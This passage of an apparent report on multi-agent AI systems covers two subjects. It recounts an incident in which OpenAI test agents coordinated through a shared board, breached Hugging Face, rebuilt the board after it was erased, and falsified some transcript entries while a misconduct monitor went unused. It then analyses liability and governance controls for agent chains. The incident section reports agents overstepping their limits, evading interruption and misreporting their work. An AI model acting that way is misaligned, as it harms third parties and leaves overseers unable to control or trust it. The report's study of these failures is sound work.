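| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the attackers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19–20 | After a new alert, OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and stops the tests |

Some staff therefore knew about the board in June, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that it existed or how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as describing a failure to notice warnings and to act on them. Hugging Face had less information. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model.

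Erasing the board only interrupted the agents, who built another within about two days. OpenAI notes that the agents' model had trained while the old board existed. OpenAI also had software that scans agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

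The biggest interruption may have been an accident. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why. By then, all eleven leading coordinators of the attack were gone.

### What controlled experiments add

METR believes the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. That is plausible, because some experiments needed one agent to take the risk and another to read the result, but nobody ran the same agents without a board for comparison. METR concedes that some of the coordination may have been a distraction, and the group had not reached its main goal by July 13. In Kim and colleagues' controlled tests, adding agents made almost no difference on average.

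Experiments can also test a suspected cause directly. In one that Kozobarich describes, researchers had some agents in a group argue for a false claim with convincing but invented evidence, and other agents later remembered the claim as true. This supports the idea that social pressure, and not only poor memory, led agents in the Village to doubt their own logs. In TerraLingua, a simulated world where agents leave written records for their successors, the records helped later agents only if those agents read and reused them. When the researchers encouraged creativity, the agents produced more records but neglected basic work such as gathering resources, and their society became less stable.

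In a case similar to the scavenger hunt, the political scientist Andy Hall asked agents to write a constitution and then use it to recommend policies. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000. The agents had incentives to make policy, but they spent more time debating procedure.

Instructions and surroundings can reverse what agents do. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' game, where the prompt told agents to maximise their own payoff, leaders exploited their members. On OpenAI's board, agents gave up their own tasks for strangers. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often its models break into infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT service. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software, or show whether the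 agents would still have formed a group.

Researchers who run a simulation also have a complete record of it, which METR did not. OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report, and agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests as far as METR could tell. METR relied on AI agents to read most of the material because there was so much of it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR warns that they may have judged the attackers too kindly or exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated.

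METR's transcripts also cover only agents that used the board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. These agents probably looked for help because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An experiment in a sealed environment could test this by giving identical agents either solvable or impossible tasks, with and without a board. Giving half of the agents a simple way to report a broken task would show whether they prefer that to recruiting one another.

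## Who is responsible when agents act across organisations

If a company's agent places an order based on false information, the company will probably have to pay for it. American law treats the agent as the company's tool, so a seller that acted in good faith can hold the company to the deal. Whether the company can recover the money from whoever passed on the false information depends on its contracts and on records that connect the agents of several organisations. Governments and researchers have published plenty of advice on keeping such records, but little of it is binding.

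### Forty payment terminals

Suppose company A runs a chain of shops. Its purchasing agent may spend up to $25,000 to replace equipment that is broken or under a safety recall. The agent pays company B's agent $50 to check A's equipment for recalls. B's agent uses company C's online tool, which collects recall notices from public web pages.

Somebody has posted a forged notice on one of those pages, and C's tool copies it. B's agent tells A's agent that all 40 of A's payment terminals need replacing by Friday, and A's agent orders new ones from a wholesaler at $500 each. The old terminals work well, but by the time a manager at A sees the $20,000 bill, the new ones are already on a lorry.

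| Company | What it knew | What it authorised | What could have stopped the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B's agent had reported a recall | Replacing recalled equipment for up to $25,000 | Asking the manufacturer, or having a manager approve large orders |
| B | C's tool listed a recall notice | Looking up recalls and reporting them | Checking the notice, or passing on its source |
| C | The notice came from a page that anyone could edit | Copying public notices | Verifying the notice, or marking it as unverified |
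| Wholesaler | A's agent had placed a valid order | Selling terminals to A | Holding the order for a day |

Each company authorised its own step, and none of them wanted the result.

### Which controls would have worked

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, provide a framework for analysing cases like this. They work at Gradient Institute and prepared the report for the Australian government. Their framework has three tiers, based on the minimum set of rules that binds both sides of an interaction:

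- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, such as the terms of a marketplace.
- In open environments, no central body sets rules, and any common standards are voluntary.

If A's agent found B's agent through a marketplace, their dealings are federated. But B has no agreement with C, whose tool relies on pages that anyone can edit, so the link between B and C is in an open environment. A can press the marketplace to require a source for every reported recall, but A has no influence over C and may not know that C exists.

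Such chains are still unusual. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in 2026 and found that few deliberately connected their agents, and that agents dealing with outsiders mostly had narrow tasks.

The framework also classifies controls by what they do. Prevention controls stop failures from happening, recovery controls limit the damage once a failure is under way, and foundational controls supply the identities and records that other controls need. The table applies some of these controls to A's order.

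| Control | Type | Effect on the $20,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| Check important facts against an outside source | Prevention | Prevents it, if A's agent asks the manufacturer |
| Have a person approve large orders | Prevention | Prevents it, if the person questions the recall |
| Delay before an order becomes final | Recovery | Lets A cancel, if somebody looks in time |
| Hard cap on total spending | Recovery | Limits the loss to the cap |
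| Shared log with signed entries | Foundational | Traces the notice to C's tool |
| Check the agent's authority again before it buys | Prevention | None, because the order was within the limit |
| Filter out hidden instructions | Prevention | None, because the notice was a false fact and not a command |
| Verify who published a tool | Prevention | None, because the tool was genuine and only its data were false |

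The last three controls protect against other failures. In an example from the framework, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A second check would have prevented that purchase but would not have helped A.

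Asking another agent whether the recall seems plausible would also be a weak safeguard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which Reid and colleagues cite, covered more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A's agent therefore needs evidence from outside the chain.

A person could check every order, but that would remove much of the benefit of having an agent. Suppose a review costs $5, one order in 1,000 is a total loss because it rests on false information, and reviewers catch 80% of these orders. A review then saves an average of $16 on a $20,000 order and 16 cents on a $200 order, so it saves more than it costs only on orders above $6,250.

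That threshold depends on how alert the reviewers are. If they approve orders by reflex and catch only 20% of the bad ones, the threshold rises to $25,000, and reviewing A's order would no longer be worth the cost. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

The framework collects controls from earlier research and leaves companies to choose among them. No one has yet tested it as a whole, so the table shows what each control should do, not how often it works.

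### What the Cooperative AI memo adds

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from September 2026, draws on a workshop held with the Brookings Institution. It sets out five areas for action, which overlap heavily with the Australian controls. In A's case, they could work as follows:

- **Identify:** standard agent IDs would connect B's agent to B.
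- **Evaluate:** a joint test could feed a false recall to all three companies' systems before they deal with real money.
- **Monitor:** software could pause sales if many of B's clients suddenly ordered terminals on the same morning.
- **Report:** A's report of the incident would warn other users of C's tool.
- **Incentivise:** liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards would give companies a reason to do all this.

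C has little reason to verify notices if A bears the whole loss. A's insurer could charge less if A's agent buys only from services that name their sources, and those services would then press C to verify them.

Reid and colleagues are more specific about who should act. They sort many controls by whether a single company, a group of companies or the operators of public infrastructure can apply them. The Foundation took up that question in a follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet*.

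### Four records

To work out what happened, an investigator needs an identity for each agent, a link from that identity to a principal, the limits of each agent's authority, and a log.

The identity has to belong to one running agent, not only to a model or a product. If B runs 200 copies of its agent, the name "B's recall checker" doesn't show which copy sent the message. An agent with a clear identity may still be impossible to trace to its principal. If B's copies all log in through one account, for example, the records may not show which client each one was working for. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, security researchers could connect more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 people.

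The limits of authority should narrow at every step of the delegation chain:

1. A's manager lets the purchasing agent replace recalled equipment for up to $25,000.
2. The purchasing agent asks B's agent to look for recalls, with no right to spend A's money beyond its fee.
3. B's agent asks C's tool to look up a list of models.

These limits kept B's agent from touching A's money, but its message still caused A's agent to spend $20,000. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an agent that lacks permission to do something gets a permitted agent to do it. The remedy is for A's agent to check the claim in B's message before deciding whether a purchase is justified.

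The log has to cover all three companies. Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the entries for its own agents, with shared identities linking the entries. A signature stops B from later denying what it recorded, though it doesn't prove that the entry is true. They also suggest logging what an agent inferred from a message, which might show that A's agent turned "C's tool lists a recall" into "the manufacturer has confirmed a recall".

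Even a complete log wouldn't show who ought to pay. A can blame B for not checking, B can blame C, and C can point out that it never promised accurate notices. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend assigning accountability in advance. A's contract could make B liable for any fact it passes on without a source. The parties could then settle fault by checking whether the source field is missing.

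### Privacy and small operators

A competitor could learn about A's business from either of these records. B's log shows which equipment A owns, and the wholesaler's shows what A buys and when.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a compromise that participants designed at a workshop that August. An agent's owner would register it with a third-party registry and receive an identifier that works like a licence plate. The wholesaler could see that A's agent has one without learning who A is. It might ignore the identifier for a small sale, but could ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile for a large one, such as its principal, its authority and the model it runs on. A neutral party would hold the most sensitive data and release them only through a legal process after harm occurred.

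The identifiers are "pairwise", which in identity systems normally means that each counterparty sees a different one. Two wholesalers therefore can't combine their records to track A's agent, but they also can't warn each other about an agent that cheats unless the registry connects the identifiers for them. This privacy protection makes it harder to build the lasting public record that reputation and graduated sanctions depend on.

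Cost is a bigger problem for small companies. If registration and logging cost $2,000 a year, a company whose agents make 100,000 purchases pays 2 cents per purchase, while one whose agents make 200 pays $10, which is more than the profit on many small orders. Limiting checks to risky transactions would help, as would a free registry. Reid and colleagues compare what is needed to Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates websites use for secure connections. No such service exists for agents, and people who run their own agents often have nobody to issue them an ID.

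### Does A have to pay the wholesaler?

Under American law, A probably has to pay, because the order counts as A's own. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because only a person or an organisation can be one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of court decisions, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed the terms.

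If the agent had spent $30,000, A's internal spending limit might not have protected it either. When a human buyer exceeds a limit the seller doesn't know about, the company usually still has to pay if its own conduct gave the seller good reason to think the buyer had authority. A court could well apply the same reasoning to software. A signed payment mandate that shows the seller the limit gives A a much better defence, because the seller can't claim it didn't know about the limit.

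A could also argue that it ordered by mistake. When only one party was mistaken, American courts seldom release it from the contract unless the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or unless enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. Here the wholesaler had no reason to suspect a mistake.

When software acts on both sides of a deal, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer of the winning side's software had known and upheld the trades. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but it suggests that an absurd price alone may not undo a deal between programs.

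A can then try to recover its loss from B. Its chances depend on their contract, and many service contracts cap liability at the fee, which here was $50. A has no contract with C, and courts often restrict claims for purely financial losses between companies that never dealt with each other. A could also pursue the forger, who is most clearly at fault but probably the hardest to find.

### When a shopper's agent buys the wrong thing

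A also can't use Regulation E, the main US rule for disputing electronic payments, because it covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

It may not help consumers much either. Suppose a shopper gives an agent a debit card number, and the agent buys the wrong $200 coat. Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, for example to $50 if the consumer reports a stolen card within two business days. But a transfer is generally not unauthorised if the consumer gave the card to the person who made it. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even if that person exceeds the consumer's instructions, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting the person's transfers.

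These provisions concern people, and software is not a person under the rule. A bank could still argue that a shopper who gives an agent a card number is in the same position as one who lends a card to a relative. The shopper would have a stronger case if a criminal had taken control of the agent, because the commentary treats access obtained by fraud as unauthorised.

Credit cards offer more protection. Under Regulation Z, a consumer can dispute a charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. But the shop delivered exactly the coat the agent ordered, so the shopper may have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

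Stablecoin payments offer buyers the least recourse. Tech Times reports that purchases through x402 aren't covered by card dispute processes or Regulation E. It also found that neither the Federal Trade Commission nor any state regulator had proposed rules on liability for agents' purchases.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or market it under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk uses such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. Ordinary purchasing is not classed as high-risk, so most of these duties wouldn't apply to A's agent even in Europe.

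Suppose instead that A's agent screened job applicants and relied on B's agent to check their qualifications. The provider of the screening system would have to manage its risks, make it keep logs automatically and design it so that people can oversee it. A, as the deployer, would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, monitor how it works and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

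The Act also covers part of the chain by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a component or service for it. The agreement must set out the information and help the supplier will give. Most free and open-source tools are exempt, so a tool like C's could fall outside this duty. The duty is also harder to apply to an agent that finds a new supplier while it works than to a system with known parts. Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Canadian research institute Mila, has studied how to apply the Act to several interacting agents.

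Human oversight will be the hardest duty to meet. High-risk systems must allow people to oversee them effectively, but Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* describes an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. Oversight that slow would have come too late to stop A's agent, which placed its order within minutes.

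The Act provides for fines but not compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, covers software. But it compensates individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost data, and A's loss is none of these.

### Advice that can become binding

Most of the official material on groups of agents is guidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists recent examples, including a model framework from Singapore, joint advice from several countries' cybersecurity agencies and a Chinese report on safety standards for agents. These documents agree that failures can spread from one agent to another. An Australian report includes a notice that it doesn't commit the government to any course of action, and a company doesn't break the law by ignoring the report.

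Guidance can still acquire legal force. If A and B write the Australian controls into their contract, B has a legal duty to A to follow them. A marketplace can make them a condition of entry, and a government can require its suppliers to follow them. A court deciding whether B took reasonable care might also consider what official advice recommended at the time, although it wouldn't have to follow that advice.

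### Should agents have to register?

Registration would have done little to help A, which already knew who B and the wholesaler were. A did not know the forger, who needed only a web page. The main reason to require registration is that some agents have owners who are hidden or have lost control of them, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hadfield and colleagues warn that future attacks may be harder to trace, and that victims of an untraceable agent have nobody to sue.

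Criminals have no reason to register their agents honestly, so registration works mainly by having banks, cloud companies and other services refuse agents without a valid ID. Those refusals could also shut out hobbyists and small companies, and force people to keep proving that they are not agents. Hadfield and colleagues would therefore make the requirements stricter only for riskier acts, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips.

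Agents are also harder to register than people or cars because they can split, merge and copy themselves. Cancelling an ID is difficult too, because without a central authority, a registry can't reliably notify everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but work poorly for long-running agents.

Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* supports registries of models, unique system IDs and central incident reports, and uses maritime law as a model for international cooperation. But many shipowners register their ships in countries with low fees and light rules, and owners of agents could choose a lenient registry in the same way.

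### Should an agent be a legal person?

Legal personality would go further than registration by letting an agent own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, as a company can. Hadfield and colleagues describe one version, the "A-corp", which people would own but only agents would operate. Argentina's Congress is considering a proposal of this kind from President Javier Milei, and a similar one appeared in Delaware in July 2026.

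Supporters argue that a legal person can have duties, such as paying taxes and acting in its principal's interest, as well as rights. Other companies might be more willing to deal with a business run by agents if they could sue it for breaking a contract.

The main objection to making agents legal persons is that existing law already provides somebody to sue, and the change could remove that defendant. Suppose B turns its recall checker into a separate legal person with $500 in its account. A wins a $20,000 judgment against the checker but collects only $500, while B keeps its earlier profits. Companies already use subsidiaries to limit their liability, but agents would make it cheap to create a new legal entity for every job.

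In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. The argument might have succeeded if the chatbot had been a legal person.

Lawmakers could require each agent to hold enough capital or insurance to cover the harm it might cause. A would then get its $20,000, but lawmakers could instead require B to carry the insurance, without making the agent a legal person. The case for legal personality is stronger when an agent has no principal left, for instance because the company that started it has closed. A victim could then sue the agent itself, but would still need to find money to collect and somebody able to switch the agent off.
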